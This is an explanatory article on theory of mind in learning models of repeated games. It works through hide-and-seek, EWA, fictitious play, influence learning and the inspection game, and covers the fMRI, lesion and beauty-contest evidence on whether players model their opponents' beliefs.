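# Theory of mind in adaptive learning models of repeated games

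## What is theory of mind, and how do players learn without it?

Theory of mind, which many psychologists call mentalizing, is the attribution of beliefs, goals or intentions to another agent in order to predict what that agent will do. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting his pockets at the front door may conclude that he wants to get in and thinks he has lost his key. Theory of mind is also useful in games, because a player's best move depends on what the other player is about to do. A player who faces one opponent many times therefore has reason to work out how that opponent thinks. Most mathematical models of learning in games leave this reasoning out, and their players either repeat moves that have worked well or respond to opponents' past moves. Since about 2000, economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have built models that include theory of mind. The case for these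 models depends on what the simpler ones fail to explain, which is less than one might guess.

### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states as people do. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe wants and beliefs directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the cage or sat behind a box. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box.

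Sarah may have understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But she had often reached and climbed for things herself, so she may have just picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this first experiment could not decide between the two readings, and planned further experiments that might. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, surveyed twenty years of such work and judged that it had made no substantial progress. Call (2001) took a middle position, arguing that chimpanzees learn cues and can also abstract from what they know to solve new problems, but that neither ability requires them to understand anyone's mental states.

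Psychologists have a cleaner test of theory of mind for children, the false-belief task. Typically, a child watches a character put a sweet in a box and leave the room. Someone then moves the sweet to a drawer, and the experimenter asks where the character will look when she comes back. A child who answers according to where the sweet is now points to the drawer, while a child who keeps the character's belief apart from her own points to the box. If the sweet had stayed in the box, both children would have pointed there, so the task works only because the character's belief is false. The same problem arises constantly in experiments on games, where researchers can detect theory of mind only when it leads to a different prediction from the one a player would make by watching behaviour alone.

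### Hide-and-seek

In a repeated game, players play the same game, called the stage game, round after round and see what everyone chose in earlier rounds. In a simple example, a hider and a seeker each choose left or right at the same time. The seeker scores 1 if the choices match, the hider scores 1 if they differ, and the other player scores 0.

Suppose the seeker expects the hider on the left with probability q. Looking left then earns her q on average and looking right earns her 1 − q, so her best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff given her prediction, is left whenever q is above one half. No pair of fixed choices can last, because the losing player would gain by switching. The game instead has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose each side at random half the time and neither gains by changing strategy alone. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*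 (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) restates the classical theorem that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Learning can help the seeker against a hider with habits, but not against one who randomises evenly, because then both choices earn one half on average.

Say the hider has gone right in four of the last five rounds, and the seeker has mostly looked right too. Researchers sort what she might do next by the order of theory of mind, the number of nested attributions in her reasoning:

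- At order zero she tracks behaviour only. He usually goes right, so she looks right.
- At the first order she credits him with a goal and a belief. He wants to avoid her, has seen her look right and expects her there again, so he will go left.
- At the second order she credits him with a model of her own beliefs. He thinks that she has spotted his habit and expects him on the right, so he will go left.

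The first-order and the second-order seeker look in the same place for different reasons, which shows how hard it is to infer a player's order from their choices. People also use only a few orders. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four nested steps make our species uncomfortable. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, attributed the limit to working memory, which is known to be strained by sentences like "she thinks he anticipates what she will do".

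### Learning from payoffs and learning from moves

An adaptive learner has no such thoughts. Her choices depend only on past choices and payoffs. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning, she keeps a running value V for each option, and after each round she moves the value of the option she chose part of the way towards the payoff r that it brought:

V(chosen) ← V(chosen) + α · [r − V(chosen)]

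The learning rate α sets how far the value moves. To get from values to behaviour, modellers usually use the softmax (or logit) rule, which for two options is

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · [V(left) − V(right)]))

The player chooses each option with equal probability when λ is zero, and nearly always takes the higher-valued option when λ is large. Suppose the seeker values both sides at 0.5, with α = 0.3 and λ = 5. She looks left, the hider is on the right, and she scores 0. The value of left falls to 0.5 + 0.3 · (0 − 0.5) = 0.35, the value of right stays at 0.5, and her probability of looking left next time drops from 0.50 to 0.32.

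In fictitious play she instead tracks the hider's moves, estimating the probability q that he goes left from how often he has done so, and responds to that estimate. In Ozdaglar and colleagues' version of the update, q moves towards 1 after he goes left and towards 0 after he goes right. The step shrinks as rounds accumulate, so that q always equals the share of past rounds in which he went left. If the step stops shrinking, recent moves count for more than old ones, and the rule becomes weighted fictitious play. With a fixed step of 0.3, the same round, in which the hider went right, lowers q from 0.5 to 0.35. The seeker now expects 0.35 from looking left and 0.65 from looking right, and with λ = 5 she looks left with probability 0.18. She has shifted further than the reinforcement learner did on the same evidence, because she learned about both of her options from his one move.

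Fictitious play resembles theory of mind in that the player has beliefs about the opponent. But Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that fictitious players wrongly assume a stationary opponent, one who draws every move from the same fixed distribution, when the opponent is in fact adapting too. A fictitious player also need not know the opponent's payoffs. Still, when both players in a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their beliefs converge to the equilibrium, though in some other games the process never settles. Hide-and-seek counts as zero-sum for this purpose because the two scores always add up to 1. Two players can therefore reach equilibrium without either of them reasoning about the other's mind, so equilibrium play alone is not evidence of theory of mind.

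### Beliefs that can be removed

Researchers long treated reinforcement and belief learning as fundamentally different. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, wrote down a single rule, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), that contains both. Each option j has an attraction A, which softmax turns into a choice probability. After round t the player updates two things:

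A(j, t) = [φ · N(t−1) · A(j, t−1) + w(j, t) · π(j, t)] / N(t)

N(t) = φ · (1 − g) · N(t−1) + 1

Here π(j, t) is the payoff that option j earned in round t, or would have earned, against the move the opponent actually made. The weight w is 1 for the option the player chose and δ for every other option, so δ measures how much she cares about forgone payoffs, the ones she could have had. The parameter φ makes old attractions decay, through forgetting or because she deliberately retires information that a changing opponent has made stale. N, the experience weight, sets how heavily the past counts against the newest round. Finally, g governs growth. At g = 0 attractions are averages of payoffs, and at g = 1 they pile up, so that the player can lock in to one option. (Camerer and Ho used a single parameter, ρ, where the formula above has φ · (1 − g); later papers on EWA split it up and write g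 as κ. The literature also uses κ for the influence weight in influence learning and for the highest level of reasoning in a model called CHASE; here κ is the influence weight only, and K the highest level.)

Particular settings of the three parameters give back the older rules:

| δ (forgone payoffs) | φ (decay) | g (growth) | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | Reinforcement learning on average payoffs |
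| 0 | any | 1 | Reinforcement learning on accumulated payoffs |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Best response to the opponent's last move ("Cournot") |
| 1 | between 0 and 1 | 0 | Weighted fictitious play |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Fictitious play |

The reinforcement rows differ slightly from the simple rule above because an option's attraction fades while the player isn't choosing it. The belief-learning rows are surprising because the EWA equations contain no beliefs. Two rounds of hide-and-seek show how EWA can still reproduce belief learning.

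Suppose φ = 0.5 and the hider goes right, then left. A seeker who plays weighted fictitious play starts with a weight of 0.5 on each side, which is an even belief with the strength of one observation. After the first round, she halves both weights and adds 1 to the right, which gives 0.25 for left and 1.25 for right. She divides each by their sum, 1.5, and so believes the hider will go left with probability 0.17 and right with probability 0.83. These are also her expected payoffs, because a match pays 1. After the second round, she halves the weights again and adds 1 to the left, which gives 1.125 for left and 0.625 for right. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives expected payoffs of 0.64 for left and 0.36 for right.

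A second seeker has no beliefs, only attractions that start at 0.5, with δ = 1, g = 0 and N(0) = 1. N rises to 1.5 after the first round and 1.75 after the second. In the first round, looking left would have earned 0 and looking right 1, wherever she looked. The attractions become (0.5 · 1 · 0.5 + 0) / 1.5 = 0.17 for left and (0.5 · 1 · 0.5 + 1) / 1.5 = 0.83 for right. In the second round the payoffs swap, and the attractions become (0.5 · 1.5 · 0.17 + 1) / 1.75 = 0.64 for left and (0.5 · 1.5 · 0.83 + 0) / 1.75 = 0.36 for right. The two seekers have the same numbers after every round, so softmax gives them the same choice probabilities.

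This also holds for payoffs other than 0 and 1. A fictitious player's expected payoff for an option is an average over her beliefs, which are themselves an average over her opponent's past moves. She would get the same result by directly averaging the payoffs that the option would have earned against those moves. Removing the beliefs from weighted fictitious play therefore leaves its predictions unchanged and turns it into reinforcement learning that counts forgone payoffs in full.

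People who behave like fictitious players may still have expectations about their opponents' moves. If the experimenter changed the payoffs between rounds, a player with real beliefs could recompute her values at once, while a player with stored attractions would continue from the old ones. But as long as the game stays the same, the two can't be told apart by their choices. Like the chimpanzee Sarah, a player may anticipate others' moves by learning the regularities in them, as an animal learns cues, without attributing a belief or a goal to anyone. The "belief" in fictitious play is the player's own prediction of the opponent's move, and no part of the rule represents what the opponent thinks or wants.

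These rules describe behaviour fairly well. Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of the data from three sets of experiments and predicted the rest. They estimated δ at around 0.5, so people seem to give about half weight to the payoffs they missed. EWA generally predicted better than its two special cases, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games. Camerer and colleagues later tested several models on seven games, estimating the parameters on 70 per cent of the subjects and predicting the other 30 per cent. With one set of parameters for all games (apart from λ), EWA predicted the actual choice 49 per cent of the time, a reinforcement model 46 per cent and weighted fictitious play 40 per cent. In the games with mixed equilibria, a class that includes hide-and-seek, the three models were right 36, 33 and 34 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for random guessing.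 The models' accuracy differs little in this kind of game, which much of the later work on theory of mind uses.

### What adaptive players never consider

Suppose the hider now scores 3 for hiding successfully on the left and still 1 on the right, while the seeker's scores stay the same. A seeker who thinks about the hider's payoffs will see that left has become more tempting to him. In equilibrium, she looks left three quarters of the time, because only then does he earn the same on either side (3 · 1/4 = 1 · 3/4). Her equilibrium mixture therefore depends only on his payoffs. An adaptive seeker doesn't consider his payoffs, so she starts out playing as before and changes only in response to his moves or her own resulting payoffs.

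She also ignores the fact that the hider is learning too, perhaps from her. It makes no difference to her whether she meets the same hider sixty times or a new one in every round, although only in the first case can her current choices affect how her opponent treats her later. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, start from evidence that real players do use information about others' payoffs and behave differently depending on how the experimenter pairs them. Adding "sophisticated" players, who forecast what the adaptive learners around them will do, improved on plain EWA in their data.

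In the beauty contest game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to some fraction of the average, often two thirds, wins a prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. First-time players average around 30, and choices fall over the rounds. In the experiments that Camerer and colleagues analyse in their *Behavioural Game Theory* chapter, half of the choices fell between 1 and 10 by the fifth period. EWA and belief learning both reproduced the decline but made it too slow. The fit improved substantially once the model included some players who know that the others are learning. Instead of just responding to past averages, these players anticipate the next one and "shoot ahead" of the others with a lower number.

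The market-entry games are a sharper test, because in them anticipation and adaptation lead to opposite choices. Rapoport, Lo and Zwick (2000), in *Choice of Prizes Allocated by Multiple Lotteries with Endogenously Determined Probabilities*, put 72 students in Hong Kong into groups of 18. In every round each student entered one of three lotteries, each with a single prize that went to one of its entrants at random. When the prizes are 14, 12 and 10 dollars, the equilibrium has 7, 6 and 5 entrants, which makes every entry worth 2 dollars on average. If only three people enter the 10-dollar lottery, an entry there is worth 3.33 dollars on average. Those who entered do well on average and those who stayed out can see what they missed, so adaptive learners of every kind will drift towards that lottery. A player who expects the other 17 to notice the same opportunity will stay away.

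As groups, the students came remarkably close to equilibrium, but most of them did not randomise individually as the equilibrium requires. They changed lotteries less often than it predicts, and they adjusted to the previous outcome of the same game as in anticipatory learning models, where players respond to where they expect others to go next. People who think about what others are about to do would be expected to behave this way. But an objection like the one raised about Sarah's photographs applies here too. The students played each game twelve times, and could have learned that an empty lottery tends to fill without wondering why.

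### Asking players what they expect

The evidence so far consists of choices, from which expectations are inferred. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) asked players directly what they expected. Pairs of students played 60 rounds of a two-action game much like hide-and-seek, with somewhat uneven payoffs. In equilibrium, each player chooses Green 40 per cent of the time and Red 60 per cent. Before each choice, the 28 students in the main experiment wrote down the probability that their opponent would play each colour. They could earn up to ten cents a round for accuracy, under a scoring rule that rewards honest reports most.

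Fictitious-play beliefs, which are calculated from the frequencies of the opponent's past choices, settle within a few rounds, but the students' reported beliefs kept changing to the end, by 0.28 on average from one round to the next. They differed from the fictitious-play beliefs by about 0.25, which is a wide gap given that two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average. The students' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs 75 per cent of the time and to fictitious-play beliefs about 55 per cent of the time, where tossing a coin would give 50. A softmax model that used the stated beliefs also predicted choices much better than the other learning rules did. Its mean squared error was 0.126, compared with 0.198 for EWA, 0.228 for fictitious play and 0.247 for reinforcement learning, which did about as well as a coin-toss forecast.

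The comparison somewhat favors the stated-belief model, which uses a belief the player reported seconds before each choice, while the other models use only the history of play. When Nyarko and Schotter replaced the reports with the best beliefs they could construct from past moves, that model beat EWA for only 5 of the 28 students. They also suggest that players may have chosen an action first and then written down a belief to justify it.

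The students' predictions were not clearly better than those of fictitious play, which simply counts the opponent's past moves. Under the scoring rule that Nyarko and Schotter used for payment, a student would have earned slightly more by reporting the fictitious-play belief ($4.43 against $4.26 on average). Under a linear scoring rule, which punishes bold forecasts less, the students' own predictions scored slightly better. Both differences are small, perhaps because players in this game's equilibrium are unpredictable, which leaves little pattern to detect.

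Two variations tested whether the design had produced the result. Other students, who were not asked about their beliefs, used past frequencies about as the first group had. When players met a new partner in every round, their beliefs still changed by 0.22 from round to round, even though averaging past play would seem to make more sense against changing strangers. Best-response counts were also similar, although the parameters of the fictitious-play model did differ with the matching in one test. The small effect of partners here does not contradict the claim of Camerer and colleagues that pairing matters in general, because players in a constant-sum game cannot build cooperation and have far less to gain from a lasting relationship than in a game of trust.

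Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, are less sure that players can be asked for their beliefs without affecting their play. In a similar matching-pennies game with asymmetric payoffs, they found that eliciting beliefs with a scoring rule changed how people played, though only in the early rounds and only for the players whose payoffs were strongly asymmetric. They also found that beliefs estimated from the opponent's past moves can predict choices better than stated beliefs, the opposite of what Nyarko and Schotter found. Neither measure shows whether a player reasons about her opponent's expectations. A stated belief is the probability of a move, and she can arrive at it by extrapolating a run of Reds as easily as by asking herself what her opponent expects her to do.

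## What if the opponent is learning from my choices?

A fictitious player forecasts her opponent's next move from his past ones and never considers that he is forecasting hers. Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008), in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, added one term to fictitious play to account for this, then looked for signs of this reasoning in the brains of people playing for money. Their rule is called influence learning, or influence play. Hampton's doctoral thesis behind the paper, *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain* (2007), derives the rule and describes the experiment.

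### The inspection game

An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and at the same time an employer chooses whether to inspect. In Hampton's version they earn these amounts, in cents:

| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | employee 50, employer 0 | employee 0, employer 100 |
| Employee shirks | employee 0, employer 25 | employee 50, employer 0 |

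Exactly one player earns something in each round, so the game is like hide-and-seek with unequal payoffs. In equilibrium, the employee works a fifth of the time, because only then does the employer expect to earn the same from inspecting (25 · 4/5 = 20) as from not inspecting (100 · 1/5 = 20). The employer inspects half the time.

Suppose the employer learns from the employee's choices. Each time she works, he has a little more reason to skip the next inspection, and if he skips it, she will do better by shirking. An employee who uses fictitious play doesn't anticipate this and notices that he inspects less only after he has started to do so.

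### Correcting the forecast

The influence learner starts like a fictitious player. She keeps an estimate q of the probability that her employer will skip the inspection, raising it after each round in which he skips and lowering it after each round in which he inspects. In units of 25 cents, which Hampton also uses, working is worth 2 · (1 − q) to her and shirking 2 · q. Softmax turns the difference, 2 − 4q, into her probability of working.

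She then asks what he must believe about her to be behaving this way. If he expects her to work with probability b, skipping the inspection is worth 4b to him and inspecting is worth 1 − b, a difference of 5b − 1. A softmax player with parameter λ who faces that difference skips with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · [5b − 1])). She already has an estimate of this probability, namely q, so she can solve for b:

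b = 1/5 + ln(q / (1 − q)) / (5λ)

An employer who skips inspections half the time must expect the employee to work a fifth of the time, and one who skips them more often must expect her to work more often.

Finally, she allows for the move that she has just made. He saw it, and if he learns as she does, his belief about her has moved from b towards it. The further her move was from what he expected, the more his behaviour will change. Hampton shows that, to a first approximation, the change is proportional to the gap between her move and b. Putting the steps together gives

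q ← q + η · (Q − q) + κ · (P − b)

where Q is 1 if he skipped the inspection and 0 if he inspected, and P is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked. The rule has two prediction errors. The first is her surprise at his move, weighted by the learning rate η. The second is the surprise that she thinks her move gave him, weighted by the influence weight κ. With κ = 0 the last term vanishes and the rule is fictitious play. For an employer the last term changes sign, because an employee who sees no inspection becomes less likely to work.

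Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) use this compact form in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*. In Hampton's form, the last term also contains a factor, 5q(1 − q), for how sharply the employer responds when his belief changes.

Both papers count b as a second-order belief because it is her belief about his belief. But she reasons at the first order if nested attributions are counted as in the hide-and-seek example, because she attributes a belief to him without supposing that he has any model of her beliefs. Hampton also calls fictitious play an elementary form of mentalizing, although removing the beliefs from the model doesn't change its predictions.

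### Two rounds by hand

Hsieh and colleagues gave an artificial employer the values η = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and λ = 1.5. If an employee has the same values and starts at q = 0.5, both options are worth the same to her, so she works with probability 0.5, and b is 0.2.

In round 1 she works and he inspects. The first prediction error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the second is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so her estimate becomes 0.5 − 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.43. A fictitious player's estimate would be 0.35. Working turned out well, so both types of learner are likely to work again, the fictitious player with probability 0.71 and the influence learner with probability 0.60.

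In round 2 she works again and he does not inspect. The first error is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. Her estimate of b has fallen to 0.16, so the second error is 0.84, and q rises to 0.43 + 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.68. She will now work with probability 0.25, while the fictitious player, at q = 0.545, will work with probability 0.43. Had the influence learner shirked in round 1, her correction would have been only 0.1 · [0 − 0.2] = −0.02, because the employer already expected her to shirk.

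Suppose the employer really is a fictitious player with the same η and λ, who begins by expecting her to work a fifth of the time. When he sees her work in round 1, his belief rises to 0.44, and his probability of skipping the next inspection rises from 0.50 to 0.86. Her forecast of 0.43 is closer than the 0.35 a fictitious player would forecast in her place, but she would have needed a κ of a little over 0.6 to predict this employer correctly.

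The example also shows an oddity in the rule. After round 1 her estimate of b fell, even though he had just seen her work. Because she infers his belief only from his moves, and he had inspected, she concludes that he expects shirking. A real player could instead keep count of her own moves and would conclude the opposite.

The influence learner also does not plan ahead. Hsieh and colleagues describe influence play as making choices that will influence the other player, but the rule they fit only adjusts a forecast of the opponent's behavior to account for a move the player has already made. The player then takes whichever option looks better for the next round alone. Hampton left open how players might use their influence on purpose, for instance by building a reputation.

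### Thirty players and a scanner

Hampton recruited 32 people in pairs of strangers. One member of each pair played inside a functional MRI scanner, which measures brain activity through blood oxygen, while the other played outside. They swapped roles between sessions, so each person played both employer and employee. One pair colluded, so Hampton discarded their data.

He fitted reinforcement learning, fictitious play and influence learning to the first 70 rounds of each player's choices and used them to predict the last 30. The average error per choice (the negative log-likelihood) was 0.674 for influence learning, 0.685 for fictitious play and 0.687 for reinforcement learning. Influence learning also fitted the full data better than either rival, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. But random guessing would score 0.693. The influence model gave the choices that people actually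 made a typical probability of 51 per cent, and the other two gave them a little over 50. Players in this game are trying to be unpredictable, so no model could do very well, and the brain results rest on a model that predicts behaviour only very slightly better than chance.

Hampton looked for brain activity at the moment of choice that correlated with the expected payoff of the chosen option. The influence model's estimate of this payoff correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) and the right temporal pole. The fictitious-play model's estimate correlated only weakly, in one region at the base of the frontal lobes, and the reinforcement model's estimate did not correlate with activity in any region.

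The more informative comparison used the rounds on which the models disagree. A reinforcement learner or a fictitious player tends to repeat a choice that has just won, whereas an influence learner has a reason to switch even after a win, because her opponent has seen the winning move. The influence model therefore assigns a higher expected payoff to switches than to repeats, and the other two do the opposite. When people played the employee, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was higher on switches, as the influence model predicts.

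The influence update, the term weighted by κ, correlated with activity in a different region, the superior temporal sulcus, which is a groove along the side of the temporal lobe. People whose choices more strongly favoured influence learning over fictitious play also showed a stronger influence signal in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, though the 15 people scanned are a small sample for comparing individuals.

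In Caltech's announcement of the 2008 paper, O'Doherty proposed that the superior temporal sulcus modulates the medial prefrontal cortex, which then refines expectations. Frith and Frith (2010), in *The social brain*, used influence learning as their example of how partners in a game affect each other. They also speculated that the front of the medial prefrontal cortex may have a critical role in representing that two people each know the other means to communicate. Scans can't show that a region is critical, because activity that tracks a quantity in a model might reflect the reasoning itself or something that happens alongside it, such as weighing up a difficult choice.

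### Disturbing the brain and finding it damaged

Researchers can test whether a brain region matters by temporarily altering its activity. Transcranial magnetic stimulation does this with a coil held against the scalp, which induces currents in the cortex beneath it. Hill and colleagues (2017) combined this method with the inspection game and the influence model. According to Hsieh and colleagues, the 2017 results point to the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, as the core region for the influence update. This fits the scanner result despite the different name, because the junction lies right next to the back of the superior temporal sulcus. Hill and colleagues linked the medial prefrontal cortex to related functions, such as representing the other player's strategy and bringing social information into decisions about value.

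Hsieh and colleagues ran a stricter test of the medial prefrontal cortex's role by studying people who had lost part of it. They recruited 33 such patients, 16 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 73 healthy people of similar age. Most of the patients had suffered bleeding around the brain from a burst artery at least two years earlier. Everyone played the employee for 150 rounds, earning 50 points for working when inspected or for shirking when not inspected. The experimenters introduced each participant to another "player", whose identity they hid, but the employer was actually a program running the influence model. They set its parameters from the average play of the human opponents in the 2017 study.

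No participant reported doubting that the employer was human. Using a machine in place of a human may matter little anyway. Ogawa and Kameda (2019), in *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, found that people chose similarly against a human and a machine that learned, but very differently against a program with fixed probabilities.

The patients with medial prefrontal damage earned as much as everyone else. The data were about eight times more likely if the three groups did not differ in earnings than if they did. But the patients took about a quarter of a second longer per choice than either comparison group.

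To explain the extra time, Hsieh and colleagues combined each learning rule with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a player gathers noisy evidence for one option over the other until the total reaches a boundary. The learning rule supplies the difference in value that drives the evidence. A higher boundary means a slower, more cautious choice, and a separate constant covers the time it takes to see the options and press a key.

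Neither the influence weight κ nor η differed between the groups, and for κ the data favoured no difference by about nine to one. The patients with medial prefrontal damage did have a higher boundary than the healthy participants, so they seem to have wanted more evidence before choosing. They also reported trying to influence their opponent, rating this strategy above the midpoint of a ten-point scale on average. The results did not change when Hsieh and colleagues kept only the 17 patients with damage in both hemispheres. When they mapped damage point by point across all 49 patients, no location predicted κ or η.

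The estimated difference in κ between the patients and the healthy participants was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.22 to 0.18. This interval is wide compared with the κ of 0.1 that the artificial employer used, so the estimates alone do not rule out a moderate reduction in the patients' κ. A large reduction is unlikely, because players with a higher κ earned more (a correlation of 0.52) and the patients earned as much as the healthy participants.

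The evidence about caution is weaker than the headline result. The boundary was clearly higher than in healthy people, but the data barely favoured either a difference or no difference from the patients with damage elsewhere. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the slowing is specific to social or strategic choices, but they had no comparable non-social game to test this.

### A narrow lead

All of this assumes that κ measures what it is meant to measure, and the case for including κ at all is a close one. Hsieh and colleagues compared four learning rules by the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit with a penalty for each free parameter, on which lower is better:

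| Learning rule | What the employee uses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Influence learning | His past moves and the surprise her last move gave him | 306.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | Her own payoffs | 307.42 |
| Fictitious play | His past moves | 308.37 |
| Simple influence | Only the last move of each player | 311.27 |

Influence learning has one more parameter than fictitious play, which adds a penalty of about 5 points over 150 rounds, so it had to fit about 7 points better to finish 2 points ahead. Its lead over reinforcement learning, which doesn't model the opponent, is little more than 1 point. Data from the patients with damage outside the medial prefrontal cortex slightly favoured fictitious play. However, Hsieh and colleagues simulated data from the influence model and recovered its parameters accurately, so a fitted κ is stable.

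*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 67 healthy people playing the same game. Influence learning predicted their choices best, and choices simulated from it reproduced how often they worked, switched and won. Its log-likelihood was 60 units higher (standard error about 26) than that of a model that never learns and mixes the two options in fixed proportions. Over some 10,000 choices, that is again a small gain per choice.

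Sohail and colleagues also found that people with a higher κ switched more often between working and shirking, and earned more, as the model implies. Hsieh and colleagues treat alternation as a marker of theory of mind in this game, but a fictitious player who disliked repeating herself could also produce it. After the employee works, the second prediction error is large and positive, and after she shirks it is small and negative, so the correction acts much like a reluctance to work twice in a row. None of the three teams fitted a fictitious player with this reluctance. The simple influence rule comes closest, since it responds to her own last move without attributing any belief to the employer. It did worst, but that may be because it also leaves out everything before the last round.

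The overall rate of switching doesn't show whether people use influence learning either. The 67 people worked in 34 per cent of rounds and switched in 46 per cent, while someone who worked at random at the same rate would switch in about 45 per cent. Evidence of influence learning, if the choices contain any, would have to come from the differences between people and the order of their moves.

### What the medial prefrontal cortex contributes

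The lesion results fit the imaging better than they might seem to. Hampton found the influence update mainly in the superior temporal sulcus, while the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the expected payoffs that result from it. Losing part of a region that tracks payoffs could slow decisions without removing the inference behind them, which is roughly what happened to the patients. But activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during these games can no longer be taken as a sign that the player needs the region to reason about the opponent's beliefs. The same caution applies to newer imaging, such as *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi and colleagues, 2026), which links a network that includes this region to the way people revise their beliefs about an opponent.

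The patients' brains also had at least two years to adapt, so other regions may have taken over. The damaged areas were small, about two cubic centimetres on average, and unevenly spread, so Hsieh and colleagues could have missed a spot that matters. The temporoparietal junction is the obvious candidate for the region the patients relied on. Only three comparison patients had damage there, too few to show whether such damage lowers κ.

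## Can a player teach opponents who learn?

Economists call it strategic teaching when a player accepts a bad round now to change how her opponent behaves later. An influence learner never does this. Camerer and colleagues modeled strategic teaching in 2002, six years before Hampton's paper on influence learning, by extending EWA in two steps. They first added players who forecast how the others learn, then let some of these players plan several rounds ahead.

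### Forecasting the learners

In the sophisticated EWA model, a share 1 − α of the players are adaptive and follow the EWA rule. The remaining share α, the sophisticated players, know the rule and can predict what the adaptive players will do next. Each sophisticated player believes that the share of sophisticated players is α′, which may differ from α.

Let a(k) be the probability that an adaptive opponent will choose option k in the next round, and s(k) the same probability for a sophisticated opponent. The sophisticated player values her own option j at

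V(j) = Σ over k of [(1 − α′) · a(k) + α′ · s(k)] · π(j, k)

where π(j, k) is her payoff from j when the opponent plays k. Softmax then gives her choice probabilities:

s(j) = exp(λ · V(j)) / Σ over m of exp(λ · V(m))

The term in square brackets is her forecast, which requires her to know her opponents' payoffs. The probabilities s appear in both equations because what a sophisticated player does depends on what she thinks other sophisticated players will do. Anyone fitting the model therefore has to find values that satisfy both equations at once.

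The beauty contest game illustrates the effect of α′. Suppose seven players aim for 0.7 times the average, the adaptive players are all about to choose 30, and there is no noise in the choices. A sophisticated player who thinks she is the only one (α′ = 0) chooses the x that solves x = 0.7 · (6 · 30 + x) / 7, which is 20. If she thinks three of the other six are like her (α′ = 0.5), she expects them to choose x too, so the equation becomes x = 0.7 · (3 · 30 + 4x) / 7 and she chooses 15. If she thinks all six are like her (α′ = 1), she chooses 0.

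A sophisticated player can lose by wrongly believing she is the only one. Suppose four of the seven players are sophisticated and each believes this. They all choose 20, the other three players choose 30, and the target is 17. A player who had expected the other three sophisticated players to choose 20 would have chosen about 17 and won the prize alone.

At α = 0 the model is plain EWA. At α = α′ = 1 the adaptive players drop out of the forecast, and every player makes a noisy best response to everyone else's noisy best responses. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. Players then have nothing to learn, because past rounds entered the equations only through a(k). As λ grows, the noise disappears and the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. In the hide-and-seek game where the hider scores 3 for hiding on the left, the seeker looks left 58 per cent of the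 time at λ = 1 and the hider goes left 66 per cent of the time. At λ = 5 the seeker's figure is 73 per cent and the hider's is 60. In the limit they are 75 and 50, the game's mixed equilibrium.

A sophisticated player with α′ = 0 reasons at the first order, because she assumes that her opponents learn but do not model her. When α′ is above zero, she reasons about players who reason about players like her, and so on without end. The model therefore allows players with no theory of mind, players with first-order theory of mind, and players whose reasoning never stops, but not players who stop at the second or third order.

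### Numbers that fall too fast for adaptive learners

Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to beauty contests that 196 students played in groups of seven for ten rounds. Among players new to the game, they estimated that the share who were sophisticated (α) was 0.24, but that these players behaved as if the share (α′) were 0. Among players who had already played a version of the game, α was 0.77 and α′ was 0.41, so the sophisticated players still underestimated how many others were sophisticated.

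The data rejected both plain EWA (α = 0) and the restriction α = α′ = 1, under which everyone is in a quantal response equilibrium.

The rise of α with experience may not mean that more players are thinking about how others learn. Someone who has watched the numbers fall in one contest may simply expect them to fall in the next and name a lower number. An EWA player can't extrapolate a trend like this, because she is drawn towards numbers that would have won in past rounds. The model has only two types of player, adaptive and sophisticated, so it would classify someone who extrapolates as sophisticated.

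A few players fit neither category and chose 100, which practically can't win. Camerer and colleagues call them spoilers. A single 100 raises the average of seven players by as much as 14 points and the target by as much as 10, enough to take the prize from a player who has reasoned her way down to zero. Perhaps the spoilers were bored or wanted to raise the others' numbers in later rounds. A sophisticated player who looks one round ahead has neither motive, so the model has to treat these choices as noise.

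### Counting the rounds to come

A forecaster becomes a teacher once she cares about what her move will do to later rounds. The second extension gives her a weight ε, between 0 and 1, on future payoffs. She compares whole plans, each of which lists her moves from the current round t to the last round T. For each plan she runs the EWA equations forward, putting in her own planned moves as the others will see them, and gets a forecast of what they will do in every remaining round. The plan is worth

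u(t) + ε · u(t+1) + ε² · u(t+2) + … + ε^(T−t) · u(T)

where u(s) is the payoff she expects in round s, given what the others will have learned by then. The value of a move now is the value of the best plan that begins with it. If ε is zero, only the current round counts and she is the sophisticated player from before.

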